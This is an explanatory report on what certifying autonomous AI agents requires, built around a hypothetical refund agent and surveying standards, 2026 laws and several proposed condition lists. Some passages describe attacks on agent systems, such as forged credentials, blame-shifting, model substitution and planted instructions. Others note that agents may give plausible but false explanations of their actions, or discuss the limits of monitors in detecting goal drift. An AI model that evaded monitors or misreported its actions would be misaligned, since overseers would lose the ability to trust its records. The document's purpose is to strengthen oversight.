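# Necessary conditions for certifying autonomous AI systems, and whether partial compliance can be enough

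## What a certificate for an autonomous AI system claims

An autonomous AI system takes consequential actions, usually through software tools, without a person approving each one. To certify such a system, a party other than its developer or operator examines it and states that it meets set conditions, for a stated scope and period. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) trace certification to the craft guilds of twelfth-century Europe, where membership was evidence of a craftsman's skill, and describe how it later extended from people to machines and then to programs. They also found that most standards at the time covered autonomy little or not at all.

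The conditions for certifying an AI agent usually fall into three categories. Observability means that people can see what the system does as it happens and reconstruct it afterwards. Bounding means that a mechanism the system cannot change limits which of its actions take effect. Independent verification means that someone can check the operator's claims without having to trust the operator. Assessors often group related controls, such as those for logging, into a control layer and judge them together. Systems that meet only some of the conditions are the hard cases. Some proposals would refuse to certify them, while many established certification regimes accept a substitute for the missing condition, set a deadline for meeting it, or certify the system for a narrower scope.

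A hypothetical retailer runs an AI agent that reads orders, emails customers and pays refunds of up to $200 each and $5,000 a day. Nobody approves individual refunds. The agent has two gaps. The retailer cannot recall a refund after the agent pays it, and only the retailer, as operator, holds the log of the agent's actions. If the limits hold, the agent can pay at most 25 $200 refunds a day and a little over $1.8 million a year.

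### Certificates, audits, declarations and permissions

ISO and the IEC, two international standards bodies, set the standard vocabulary. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines conformity assessment as a demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements. The object may be a product, a process, a system or a whole organisation. An attestation is the formal statement that follows the demonstration. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry that reproduces the ISO/IEC wording, reserves "declaration" for a provider's attestation of its own work. The companion entry, Gaia-X's *Certification*, defines certification as attestation by a third party.

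"Third party" has a stricter meaning here than in ordinary speech. ISO/IEC require a third party to be independent of the provider and to have no user interest in the object being assessed. If a payment company that relies on the refund agent sent its own engineers to inspect the agent, that would be a second-party check. An inspection by a consultant whom the retailer hires and controls is a first-party check, however reputable the consultant.

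An audit can end in a finding of degree, because under the ISO/IEC definition the auditor gathers information and evaluates "the extent to which" the object fulfils the requirements. An auditor who reports that the refund agent logs 97% of its actions may have finished the job. A certifier with the same finding still has to decide whether to issue the certificate, which is when partial compliance becomes a problem.

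Permission to operate is separate from certification. A regulator, platform or account holder grants it, and may do so without a certificate or withhold it despite one. Zhang and Xu (2026) argue in *Delegation Rights* that technical certification is "necessary but not sufficient" for an AI agent that acts inside a person's account on a digital platform, because the account holder must also authorise the agent, knowing which data it will see, which actions it may take and for how long. A certificate also does not settle who pays when something goes wrong. Gaia-X repeats the ISO/IEC note that an attestation does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee.

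### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A traveller boarding an international flight must have a valid passport and a ticket, and must reach the gate before it closes. Each is a necessary condition, so the airline must turn away anyone who fails to meet it, and a first-class ticket does not make up for a missing passport. The three conditions form a sufficient set if meeting all of them justifies letting the traveller board. If the destination also requires a visa, a traveller could meet all three and still have no right to board, because the list is correct but incomplete. Similarly, the refund agent could keep a perfect log, obey its limits and open its records to outsiders while paying refunds to the wrong customers, if no condition on the list covers who receives the money.

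Travellers who lose their passports can cross many borders with emergency travel documents from a consulate, because the strictly necessary condition is acceptable proof of identity and nationality rather than a passport specifically. Certifiers call such a substitute a compensating control, which is a different safeguard that they accept in place of a required one because it meets the same purpose. Much of the argument over partial compliance depends on whether a condition names a specific safeguard or the purpose it serves. The refund agent clearly fails "the operator can recall any payment", but it might meet "no run of wrong payments can cost more than a set sum", since its daily limit restricts such losses.

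A conjunctive rule requires a system to meet every condition separately, while a compensatory rule allows strength on one condition to offset weakness on another, as good coursework can make up for a poor exam mark. A conjunctive rule still allows compensating controls, because an adequate substitute satisfies the condition's purpose. Under a compensatory rule, the condition can stay unsatisfied as long as something else outweighs it.

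The ISO/IEC definitions have no term for a certificate stating that a system nearly meets the requirements. They leave the content of the requirements to each scheme, which is the set of rules that names the objects, the requirements and the method of assessment. A lenient scheme can therefore set a looser requirement, certify a smaller object or issue a certificate that is valid for less time, and the resulting statement of conformity will still be true. Its value depends on what the reader takes it to cover.

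### Four kinds of partial compliance

Partial compliance covers four situations that a single word tends to blur. Suppose that a scheme requires the refund agent to write a log entry for every action, and that the retailer falls short:

- The condition is unmet: the agent writes no log at all.
- The agent meets the condition in degree: it logs 97 of every 100 actions.
- The agent meets it for part of the scope: it logs every refund and none of its emails.
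- The agent meets it for part of the time: logging stops for two hours of maintenance each night, or begins in March under a certificate that runs from January.

The distinction matters because each kind of gap calls for a different repair. A narrower certificate may deal with a gap in scope, but it does not fix a log that drops entries at random. A log that is 97% complete could be missing random entries, only refunds above $150 (where the most money is at stake), or everything from eleven days last year. An assessor has to find out which actions are missing to interpret the figure.

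The agent has two gaps. It does not meet the condition of independent verification, because only the retailer holds the log and no outsider can examine it. The agent also has no way to recall refunds, and how to classify this gap depends on what the certificate covers. If the certificate covers everything the agent does, a condition that actions be reversible fails for refunds but not for reading orders, so the agent meets it for only part of the certificate's scope. If the certificate covers only refunds, the same agent does not meet the condition at all.

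### Why the claim names a system, its tools, a task and a period

A reader would therefore learn very little from a certificate for "the refund agent". Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one, which agent to submit and which tools, data flows and deployment to include. Zeltser advises buyers to find out exactly which of these, and which model versions, the audit covered, since a vague scope usually means that the certificate does not match what the buyer uses.

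A certificate also has to identify more than the underlying model, because an application's behaviour depends on its prompts, the documents it retrieves and the filters around it. The British Standards Institution (BSI) therefore tests finished applications in one of its new schemes, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. Tools matter even more, because they determine what an error can do. Because the refund agent has a payment tool, misreading an order can lose money that nobody can get back, whereas without the tool the same mistake could only lead to a wrong email.

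Zhang and Xu give the fullest argument for tying a certificate to a task. They write that permission to compare product listings should not automatically authorise payment, just as permission to summarise messages should not authorise sending them. They would tighten the standard when an agent moves from handling information to taking action, and tighten it further for actions that are irreversible, involve a significant sum of money, have legal consequences or could hurt outsiders if the agent got them wrong. Paying refunds meets at least the first two of those conditions, while reading orders meets none. By their reasoning, an assessor should not accept the agent's good record at finding orders as evidence about its payments.

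Zhang and Xu's paper is mainly an economic model of who should control an agent's access to an account, and they note that the model does not show that these design rules are the best ones. But the case for task-specific certificates does not depend on the model, because testing whether the agent finds the right order does not show whether a cleverly worded customer email could persuade it to pay twice. Each new task does require more assessment, and Zhang and Xu would limit this work by asking for only light validation of low-risk tasks.

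Fisher and colleagues distinguish a system's level of autonomy, which is how far it runs without people, from its scope, which is how much it can do without them. The two can trade off, because a system with fewer functions may need less supervision in each. The refund agent has a high level of autonomy and a small scope. A certificate issued on that basis would no longer be valid if the retailer let the agent change delivery addresses as well.

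The period matters because a certificate covers future use but rests on evidence from the past. ISO/IEC distinguish verification, which can confirm claims about past events, from validation, which can confirm that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. An auditor can use last quarter's log to verify what the agent paid. A certificate for next year is closer to validation, and the evidence supporting it weakens each time someone replaces the model or edits the prompts. AIUC-1 calls for quarterly technical retests between annual audits, but Zeltser notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and advises buyers to ask separately for the latest retest.

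### Who certifies what in late 2026

Several schemes and laws now use terms such as "assessment", "audit" and "verification", but they examine very different things. The table separates those that can certify an AI system from those that are binding.

| Scheme or law | What it examines | Certificate for an AI system? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's AI management system | No | No |
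| AIUC-1 | An agent, as its vendor delimits it | Yes | No |
| BSI biometric assessment | High-risk biometric systems | Not yet with regulatory force | No |
| BSI performance assessment | A finished language-model application | No, an evaluation | No |
| BSI risk-management assessment | Risk controls for a particular product | Yes, for its risk management | No |
| EU third-party conformity assessment | Some high-risk systems | Yes | Yes, with a postponed start |
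| CERT-In audit guidelines (India) | AI systems and the controls around them | No | Unclear |
| Illinois SB 315 | A large developer's compliance | No | Yes |
| California SB 813 | Auditors who seek designation | No | Not on AI companies |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors and their audits | No | Yes, on auditors |

ISO/IEC 42001 is the easiest certificate to misread. A retailer that holds it has shown an outside body that it manages AI in an orderly way, but this is not evidence about any particular agent. ISO does not issue the certificate; according to its *Conformity assessment* page, applicants need to go to an external certification body. AIUC-1 is meant to cover the agent itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, launched it in 2025 with more than 50 controls and also sells the insurance that certification makes available.

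BSI announced its three schemes on 14 October 2026. Successful applicants receive a certificate and BSI's Mark of Trust only under the risk-management scheme, which draws on ISO/IEC 23894 and a framework from the US standards agency NIST. The biometric scheme follows the procedure in the EU AI Act, but BSI is running it as a pilot. It only prepares companies for the formal assessment until the EU designates BSI as a notified body, an assessor whose certificates count under the act. Some high-risk systems need that formal assessment before they can enter the EU market. Biometric Update reports that the EU has postponed the deadline for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the act from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

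India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, published its AI security auditing guidelines on 4 November 2026. They sort systems into risk tiers and prescribe anything from a self-assessment to regular independent audits. The guidelines use mandatory language, but Legal 500's *CERT-In's AI Security Auditing Guidelines* (2026) points out that they lack the statement of statutory authority included in CERT-In's 2025 audit policy. Hindustan Times adds that the guidelines give no start date and no consequence for ignoring them, so it would be premature to treat them as binding law.

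Illinois has gone furthest among the American states on audits. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) call its yearly independent audit a significant step beyond the California and New York laws on large developers. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires this audit of companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's safety-framework section and describes any material deviations. The finding therefore allows for partial compliance, and it covers the developer's conduct rather than certifying a model.

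The same act also shows that permission to operate can be separate from assessment. From 1 January 2027, a year before the audits begin, no such developer may operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee.

California's governor signed two bills on 9 September 2026, and neither certifies an AI system. One of them, SB 813, changed considerably before it was enacted. The heading of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a July hearing, still refers to a new AI Standards and Safety Commission, but the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) contains no commission. The law gives an existing state agency until 2028 to set up a process for designating "independent verification organizations", and it states that nobody has to engage one to develop or run an AI system. Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's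 author, describes the framework as voluntary in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

AB 1405 sets binding rules for auditors. Under the chaptered text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 only registered auditors may offer or conduct audits of the AI controls that state law requires. Their reports must state the audit's scope and limitations, including anything within the scope that they did not assess and any material gap in their evidence or access. Under that rule, an auditor of the refund agent who had seen only the retailer's own copy of the log would have to disclose it.

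Little of this requires the invented retailer to act. The Illinois duties don't apply if it builds its agent on another company's model, and a refund agent is probably not among the EU's high-risk uses. Of the routes in the table, only AIUC-1 and BSI's risk-management scheme could lead to a certificate that names the agent itself. The retailer would most likely pursue one of them because a business customer or an insurer had asked for it.

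## Drawing up the list of conditions and justifying each one

An assessor looking for necessary conditions for the refund agent can find published lists, but they disagree. Three proposals explicitly claim that their conditions are necessary. *Institutional Control Architecture* (ICA; Schreck, 2026) lists seven control layers and three further constraints, and a system must meet all ten to be certified. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) calls three requirements the "minimum conditions" for a governed group of agents. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) argues that five functions are each necessary.

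All of these authors sell or build what their lists call for. Schreck founded The Schreck Method, which offers ICA assessments and received the first ICA certificate. ICA requires different people to draft and approve a certificate, but they can belong to the same organisation, so this first certificate looks closer to a declaration than to third-party certification. Zhou works at Genupixel Technology and has built a software toolkit that implements the three requirements. Oswal and Cadeddu work at Aurite AI, which runs a control system for agents in private pilots. Their lists may still be right, but an assessor should rely on the arguments for the conditions, not on how firmly the authors state them.

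### What each list requires

Schreck defines each control layer partly by the way a system fails it.

| ICA layer | A system fails the layer when |
|---|---|
| Problem | It cannot describe its task in terms that a reviewer can evaluate |
| Data | Nobody can reconstruct where its inputs came from, who consented or how they changed |
| Decision | Nobody can trace an output back to the inputs and logic behind it |
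| Tool | It can take consequential actions that nobody can reconstruct, bound or undo |
| Failure | An unexpected condition leads to unbounded behaviour |
| Observability | An independent party cannot reconstruct events from the record |
| Incident | An incident leaves no record of what happened, the response or the lessons |

The three constraints are stricter than ICA's layers. Schreck treats each constraint as pass or fail, whereas ICA scores each layer and lets it pass with a few criteria unmet. Traceability means parties independent of the operator can reconstruct every action from a tamper-resistant log. Containment means no agent exceeds an explicit boundary and nobody deploys a capability without a control over it. Reversibility means every action has a defined and tested way to undo it.

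Read literally, these constraints rule out the refund agent for two reasons, because outsiders cannot examine its log and nobody can recall its payments. The reversibility constraint would also rule out its emails, unless sending a correction counts as undoing a message. But under ICA's description of the tool layer, actions need to be reversible only "to the extent reversibility is possible", and irreversible actions need an explicit precondition. An assessor could therefore pass the agent's payments under the tool-layer description and have to refuse them under ICA's constraints.

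Zhou starts by distinguishing what an agent can do, which its model and tools determine, from what it chooses to do, which its instructions and conversations shape. The model and tools rarely change, while the instructions and conversations change constantly. Capability integrity covers the model and tools. A cryptographic credential lists them, and any change to them voids the credential until a person or organisation reauthorises the agent. Behavioural verifiability means that someone can independently check that the agent ran the process it declared, for example by rerunning the model on the recorded inputs. Interaction auditability means that every exchange between agents, or between an agent and a person, leaves a tamper-evident record.

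Oswal and Cadeddu build their list from questions about a single action:

- Discovery: does anyone know that this agent exists?
- Identity: what is it, provably?
- Governance: may it take this action, decided before the action takes effect?
- Attestation: what happened, in a form that someone else can check?
- Supply chain: what is the agent made of, and has that changed?

Two older lists come from authors with different aims. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) ask when people remain in control of a machine that acts without them, and so remain responsible for what it does. They give two necessary conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. The second, tracing, requires the system's actions to lead back to at least one person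 in the chain of design and use. That person must have "a proper moral understanding", according to the original wording quoted in *Many roads lead to Rome*.

The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network of safety engineers, published the longest list, with 44 objectives, in *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SCSC-153B). The objectives range from the quality of training data to the training of maintenance staff. Engineers can put less effort into an objective when the stakes are low, but they cannot drop it. The document guides safety work and leaves the details of certification to each industry.

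The refund agent would get a different result under each list. Only ICA requires every action to be reversible. A log that only the retailer can examine also fails under ICA, whereas Zhou's prototype lets the company that deploys the agents run the ledger and relies on that company not to leave records out. Two lists of necessary conditions can differ without contradicting each other, because either may be incomplete. They conflict once someone claims that a list is sufficient. If Zhou's three requirements were enough for a certificate, reversibility could not also be necessary.

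### Reasoning from past failures

Schreck says the seven layers came from observation, because failures of autonomous systems in production "cluster across exactly these seven categories". The ICA paper does not give a count of the failures or list the systems. But even excellent records of failures would not be enough to show that a layer is necessary.

Suppose investigators find that 90 of 100 failed agents lacked a certain control, and that 900 of 1,000 agents that worked well also lacked it. The control was missing at the same rate in both groups, so its absence from the failed agents is not strong evidence that lacking it contributed to failure.

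| | Lacked the control | Had the control |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 90 | 10 |
| Worked well | 900 | 100 |
| Share that failed | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Agents without the control failed at exactly the same rate as agents with it, so most failed agents lacked it only because most agents did. The control is also not necessary for an agent to work well, since 900 agents worked well without it.

The control would look valuable if only 100 of the 1,000 sound agents had lacked it. In that case, 47% of the agents without it would have failed, compared with about 1% of those with it, and an insurer would have good reason to charge more for agents without it. The control still would not be strictly necessary, because 100 agents did well without it. Evidence that a control lowers risk can justify giving it weight in an assessment, but refusing every system that lacks it needs a stronger argument.

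Another difficulty is the breadth of ICA's categories. Almost any failure involves a problem, some data, a decision or an unexpected condition, so failures would fall within the seven layers even if the layers had little to do with their causes. The incident layer, for example, covers what people do after something has gone wrong, so a missing incident plan can make a failure worse but can hardly have caused it.

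### Testing a necessity claim on data

Jan Dul, a management researcher in Rotterdam, developed a method for testing whether a condition is necessary and set it out in *Necessary Condition Analysis* (2016). The method looks for cases that should not exist if a factor is necessary, whereas most statistical methods estimate the factor's average effect. In the table above, the agents that worked well without the control are such cases.

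The method also handles conditions that systems can meet to varying degrees. Suppose an analyst plots 200 refund agents, with the share of actions each one logs on the horizontal axis and the share of wrong payments its operator catches within a week on the vertical axis. If good logging is necessary for catching most errors, the top left corner of the plot will be empty, because no operator with a poor log catches most errors. The bottom right corner may still contain many agents, since an operator can keep a complete log and never read it.

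Dul draws a ceiling line along the upper edge of the points. The effect size, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the empty area above the line divided by the whole area in which points could fall. Suppose that no agent logging less than half of its actions has a catch rate above one half, and that points fill the rest of the plot. The effect size is then 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, which is medium on Dul's rough scale. The line also shows how much of the condition an operator needs for a given result. In this example, a catch rate above one half requires logging at least half of all actions. To test whether chance could explain the empty corner, the analyst can randomly re-pair the logging figures with the catch rates thousands of times and count how often an equally large empty corner appears.

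An empty corner still does not prove that a condition is necessary. Careful companies may both keep good logs and hire good reviewers, so their agents' good results could be due to the reviewers rather than the logs. One mismeasured agent can make an empty corner look occupied, or an occupied one look empty. The sample must also include enough agents that lack the condition, which is a particular problem for certifiers. A company that both certifies and insures agents would have useful claims records, but they would cover only agents that had already met its conditions, so it would need data on the applicants it turned away.

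None of the three proposals compares deployed agents that meet a condition with those that do not. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that they report no measured outcomes and say they would need a larger and more varied set of deployments to do so.

### Removing one requirement at a time

Zhou lists 12 attacks, works out which requirements defend against each, and counts how many attacks succeed when one or two requirements are missing. This test needs no record of real failures.

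| Missing requirement | Undefended attacks, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Capability integrity | 6 |
| Behavioural verifiability | 3 |
| Interaction auditability | 4 |
| Capability integrity and behavioural verifiability | 9 |
| Capability integrity and interaction auditability | 10 |
| Behavioural verifiability and interaction auditability | 6 |
| None | 0 |

The first three counts add up to 13 rather than 12 because the attack in which agents shift the blame for a bad outcome is counted twice, since defending against it takes both behavioural verifiability and interaction auditability. Removing any requirement leaves at least one attack open, so none is redundant. Although this argument depends entirely on the 12 attacks, it supports the list better than a catalogue of failures would, because it gives a specific reason for each requirement.

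The attack counts depend on how the list divides the attacks. In three of the six attacks that capability integrity stops, an agent passes on authority it does not have, by issuing a credential above its own level, forging a chain of credentials or delegating too many times. Grouping these as one attack would cut the count from six to four without changing the danger.

The list also leaves out threats that matter for the refund agent. Zhou assumes that attackers can take over agents but not the people and organisations in charge of them. The 12 attackers therefore don't include a retailer that deletes embarrassing refunds from its own log, so the test cannot show whether someone else needs to hold the log. The list doesn't cover honest mistakes either, such as misreading an order and paying the wrong customer.

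What counts as a defence also varies. In two of the attacks, someone plants false information or instructions that spread through the agents' work. Zhou reports that the framework does not stop these attacks, although its records let investigators trace them afterwards. If an attacker used one to trigger a refund, the retailer would learn how it happened but could not get the money back.

The requirements are also less separate than they appear from the counts. Checking an agent by rerunning its model requires an authentic copy of the original input, which comes from the interaction records. Without those records, this form of behavioural verifiability also fails, and the number of undefended attacks rises from four to six. The number stays at four only if the operator verifies behaviour in some other way, such as with secure hardware.

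In Zhou's live tests, the full system detected all seven attacks in a working group of agents, while the standard tools used for comparison detected none. These results do not show whether each requirement is necessary, because no test compared the full system with a version missing one requirement. In one test, an agent ran a different model from the one on its credential, and the capability check caught it. The removal table lists behavioural verifiability as the requirement that stops model substitution, but this test suggests that the requirement needed depends on how well the attacker hides the switch.

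According to Zhou, when behavioural verifiability is unavailable, the system falls back on the other two requirements and still protects against nine of the 12 attacks. Zhou calls this "graceful degradation", which seems inconsistent with treating behavioural verifiability as a minimum condition. An operator who faces only those nine attacks could reasonably ask why its agent needs behavioural verifiability.

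### Asking what no other part can supply

Oswal and Cadeddu argue that none of their five functions can be replaced by the other four. Identity checks, permission rules and records all depend on an agent presenting itself, so none of them can reveal an agent that never does. A system that decides which actions to allow cannot be the only source of evidence about its own decisions. An agent with a compromised component can prove its identity, request only permitted actions and leave an accurate record, so the first four functions could all work even though the agent was not what its operator believed.

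These arguments show that the five functions serve different purposes, but whether a certificate needs all five depends on what it covers. A company that wants to govern all of its agents has to discover them first, while an assessor of one named refund agent already knows that it exists. Discovery would still matter to that assessor if the certificate guaranteed that the retailer could lose no more than $5,000 a day, because an unknown second agent using the same account could push losses past that limit.

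Showing that no other condition on the list does a particular job also doesn't rule out that something outside the list could. For example, the retailer's bank keeps its own record of every refund, which could partly replace attestation for payments, though not for emails. Oswal and Cadeddu don't claim that their list is complete. They kept supply chain on it even though their own control system does not yet check it while agents are running, which is evidence against the suspicion that they simply listed their product's features.

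They also say when their approach is unnecessary. Simple checks inside the agent's own software are enough if the agent's possible actions are few and fixed, it deals with nobody outside a single circle of trust, and no third party will ever need convincing of what it did. The refund agent has only three kinds of action, but it deals with customers. Its certificate also exists to convince third parties, so the decision to seek one is enough to rule out relying on simple checks.

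### Deriving conditions from an account of responsibility

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derive their conditions from a theory of when people are responsible for their actions, by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, rather than from failure data or a list of attacks. On that theory, a person's way of deciding must respond to reasons, and it must be the person's own. Someone acting under a powerful drug fails the first test, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend both tests to decisions that people make through machines, and call the resulting conditions tracking and tracing.

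They define tracking more precisely, using an idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. The system must be right, and it must also be disposed to respond correctly if the facts were different. Their example is an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It gave good answers on its usual photographs, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A refund agent would have the same flaw if it paid whenever an email contained the words "arrived broken". It would treat honest customers correctly, but it would be tracking a phrase instead of the condition of the goods.

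This method gives the clearest reason for each condition, but its conclusion depends on the theory it starts from. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven choose Fischer and Ravizza's theory as a promising basis and do not defend it against its rivals, so a reader with another view of responsibility could reject tracking or tracing. They also say that a system under meaningful human control may pursue bad goals. For example, an agent could faithfully follow the wishes of a retailer that wanted to turn down valid claims. Tracking and tracing are necessary for a certain kind of control, and a certifier who wants to require them must separately explain why the certificate should depend on that control.

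Turning these conditions into pass-or-fail rules is also difficult. According to *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, a system satisfies tracking to a greater or lesser degree. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes a tracing score for automated driving that rates how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. A certification scheme would have to decide what degree of tracking and tracing is enough. Simply adding a human supervisor would not avoid the problem because, as *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* points out, a person overseeing a system that works far faster than people can may have no real effect on it.

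The Safety Critical Systems Club justifies its objectives less ambitiously. Its working group compared them with other frameworks and published research to see whether anything important was missing. This is a reasonable check on coverage, but lists may agree only because their authors read the same literature. The group acknowledges that the objectives rest more on theory than on practice and are not yet "proven through use".

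### Safety and the knowledge of safety

All of these methods go wrong when an author infers "a system without this is unsafe" from "we could not trust a system without this". A refund agent with no log could pay every refund correctly for a year. That would refute the claim that a log is necessary for safety, but not the claim that nobody could know the agent was safe without a log or some equally good evidence.

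The second claim is easier to defend because it is harder to find a counterexample. One safe system that lacks the condition would refute the first claim, and among many varied systems there is likely to be one. To refute the second, a critic has to explain how someone could know that the system is safe without the condition, which means producing other evidence. If the bank's statements are good enough, the assessor can keep the condition and reword it as "a record of payments that the retailer cannot alter". The second claim also follows from the fact that a certificate is a statement based on evidence. A certifier who lacks adequate evidence must refuse the certificate, even if the system happens to be safe.

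Schreck's ordering of the constraints shows how easily the two claims can be confused. ICA puts traceability before containment because, Schreck argues, limits on a system mean little unless it can trace its past actions. But a payment server that rejects every refund above $200 contains the agent whether or not anyone keeps a log. Without a log, the assessor lacks evidence that the server rejected those refunds.

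Oswal and Cadeddu describe a component of their own system that was supposed to verify records but verified nothing for 50 days while reporting that it was ready. The records might have been perfect throughout, but the component's reports were no evidence of that.

Applied to the refund agent, the distinction changes which conditions belong on the list.

| Candidate condition | Could a safe agent lack it? | Could an assessor know that the agent is safe without it? |
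|---|---|---|
| A record of every payment | Yes, if it pays correctly | Only with another record, such as the bank's |
| Access to the record for someone other than the retailer | Yes | Not without trusting the retailer |
| A payment limit that the agent cannot change | Yes, if it never overpays | Only with very strong evidence about its behaviour |
| Notice of changes to its model and tools | Yes, if the changes are harmless | Not once something important has changed |
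| The ability to recall a refund | Yes, if its errors are rare or small | Yes, if a limit keeps losses acceptable |
| A search for the retailer's other agents | Yes | Yes, unless they share its account |

No condition in the table is strictly necessary for safety, because a well-behaved agent could be safe without meeting any of them. Several are necessary for knowing that the agent is safe, once the assessor words them in terms of what they are meant to achieve. The case for requiring the ability to recall refunds is the weakest for this agent, but leaving it out is justified only if the payment limit works and a loss of $5,000 a day is acceptable. The case for requiring it would be much stronger if the agent could empty the retailer's bank account in one transfer.

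Conditions of knowledge do have a limit. They can justify refusing a certificate, but meeting them does not make an agent any safer.

### Why ICA treats necessity and sufficiency differently

Schreck holds "strongly" that the seven layers are necessary and "provisionally" that they are sufficient. If a system fails in a way the seven layers do not cover, Schreck expects to amend the framework and publish a new version. This caution about sufficiency makes sense because one new kind of failure is enough to show that a list is incomplete, and people keep giving agents new tools and tasks.

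The insistence that every condition is necessary is harder to justify. It is partly a matter of definition, because the owner of a scheme can make any condition necessary for its own certificate by refusing every applicant that fails it. Refusing those systems does not show that they are unsafe, and it hides the evidence that could prove the condition unnecessary. A sound system that lacks one layer will never appear among ICA's certified systems, and because it has not failed, it will not appear in a catalogue of failures either.

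The amendments that Schreck anticipates would only make the list longer, but a list can also shrink. After applying an earlier version of its objectives to several projects, the Safety Critical Systems Club's working group clarified one objective, found that this made another unnecessary, and deleted the unnecessary one.

There is a case for being slower to remove a condition than to add one. An unnecessary condition burdens developers of sound systems, who must meet it or be refused a certificate, whereas a missing condition harms people who relied on the certificate and had no say in what it covered. But if certifiers revise the list only in response to failures, they will keep adding conditions without finding out which ones were worth having. To find out, they would have to follow the systems they refuse and see how many later fail.

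## Testing whether the system's behaviour can be observed and reconstructed

All three lists whose authors claim necessity require a record of what the agent did. An assessor can test such a record by trying to use it. Under ICA's traceability constraint, Schreck gives no credit for a best-effort reconstruction. An assessor of the refund agent could run the test in four steps:

1. Choose past actions at random from the whole period, without warning the retailer which ones.
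2. Rebuild each action from the record alone: what triggered it, which inputs the agent used, which tools it called, what approval allowed it and how it ended.
3. Write down whatever is missing before asking anyone to explain it.
4. List actions from outside systems, such as the bank's, and look for any that the record lacks.

Suppose the sample includes an $80 refund from 14 May. The log contains the customer's email, the order, the call to the payment tool and the tool's confirmation. Nobody approves individual refunds, so the assessor has to look for the rule that authorised this one. The log doesn't show which version of the refund policy the agent was using that day, so the assessor can establish what the agent did but not whether the policy allowed it.

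Writing down the gaps first matters because the system under assessment may supply the explanation. Schreck observes that AI systems increasingly write the documentation, fill the dashboards and draft the incident reports that auditors rely on. If asked why it paid the $80, the agent can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the payment.

Sample size limits what an assessor can conclude from finding no failures. If 1% of refunds were impossible to reconstruct, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, since 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05. The same sample would miss a fault that affects one refund in 10,000 about 97% of the time. An assessor concerned about rare but expensive errors should therefore examine extra refunds near the $200 limit.

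### What a tamper-evident log proves

An append-only log lets the agent add entries but not change or delete them. This protection depends on who controls the storage. If the retailer's administrators can switch the setting off, they can then edit the log.

Hash-linking a log makes later changes to it detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data, and changing a single character of the data produces a different fingerprint. In a hash-linked log, each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone changes the amount in entry 400 from $180 to $80, that entry's fingerprint no longer matches the copy in entry 401.

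But someone who controls the whole log can change entry 400 and then recalculate every later fingerprint, leaving a chain that looks consistent. To detect this, an outsider has to keep a copy of a recent fingerprint. If the retailer sent the latest one to the assessor every evening, the assessor could detect any later change to the entries made before then. Hash-linking therefore does little to protect the refund agent's log from undetected changes as long as the retailer alone keeps the log and the fingerprints.

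Even with an outside copy, the chain proves only that nobody has altered the entries since the outsider received the fingerprint. It does not prove that the log is complete, because an action the agent never logged leaves no break in the chain. It also does not prove that the entries are true. If the agent writes "customer returned the goods" when no parcel arrived, the false entry still gets a valid fingerprint.

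### Matching the log with the bank's records

An assessor who chooses refunds only from the log cannot find a refund that the log omits, so the assessor also has to start from the bank's list of payments and trace them back to the log. For example, if last quarter's log contains 6,000 refunds and the bank's list contains 6,012, the assessor would match them one by one on date, amount and payment reference.

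| Where the refund appears | Number |
|---|---|
| In both the log and the bank's list | 5,990 |
| In the log only | 10 |
| In the bank's list only | 22 |

In total, 32 refunds fail to match, although the totals differ by only 12. The 10 that appear only in the log may be payments that failed or that the bank had not yet processed. The 22 that appear only in the bank's list are more worrying, because money left the account with no record in the log. The cause could be a logging fault, a second agent using the same account or an employee who deleted entries. The assessor has to find out which before deciding how the missing records affect certification.

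To check the agent's emails, the assessor would need delivery records from the company that handles the retailer's mail. The order database may keep a list of who read what, but if the retailer runs the database, that list is weaker evidence than the bank's records. Some actions leave no trace outside the agent's own software, so the assessor cannot carry out the fourth step for them.

### When two different runs leave the same record

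*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a better monitor, such as another AI model that reads the log and flags anything wrong, cannot always replace this matching. In the paper, a system drifts when the goal it pursues departs from the one a person or institution set for it. The system's internal record is everything it can read, including its inputs, outputs and logs. A monitor certifies the system only if its verdict is correct on every run that deployment conditions allow, with no false alarms and no missed cases.

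Their Proposition 1 assumes that two possible runs leave exactly the same record, although the system kept its goal in one and drifted in the other, and that the monitor reads only that record. The monitor therefore receives identical input in both cases and must return the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them. Adding more monitors doesn't help, because each of them also receives the same input in both cases, and any method of combining their verdicts then produces the same answer.

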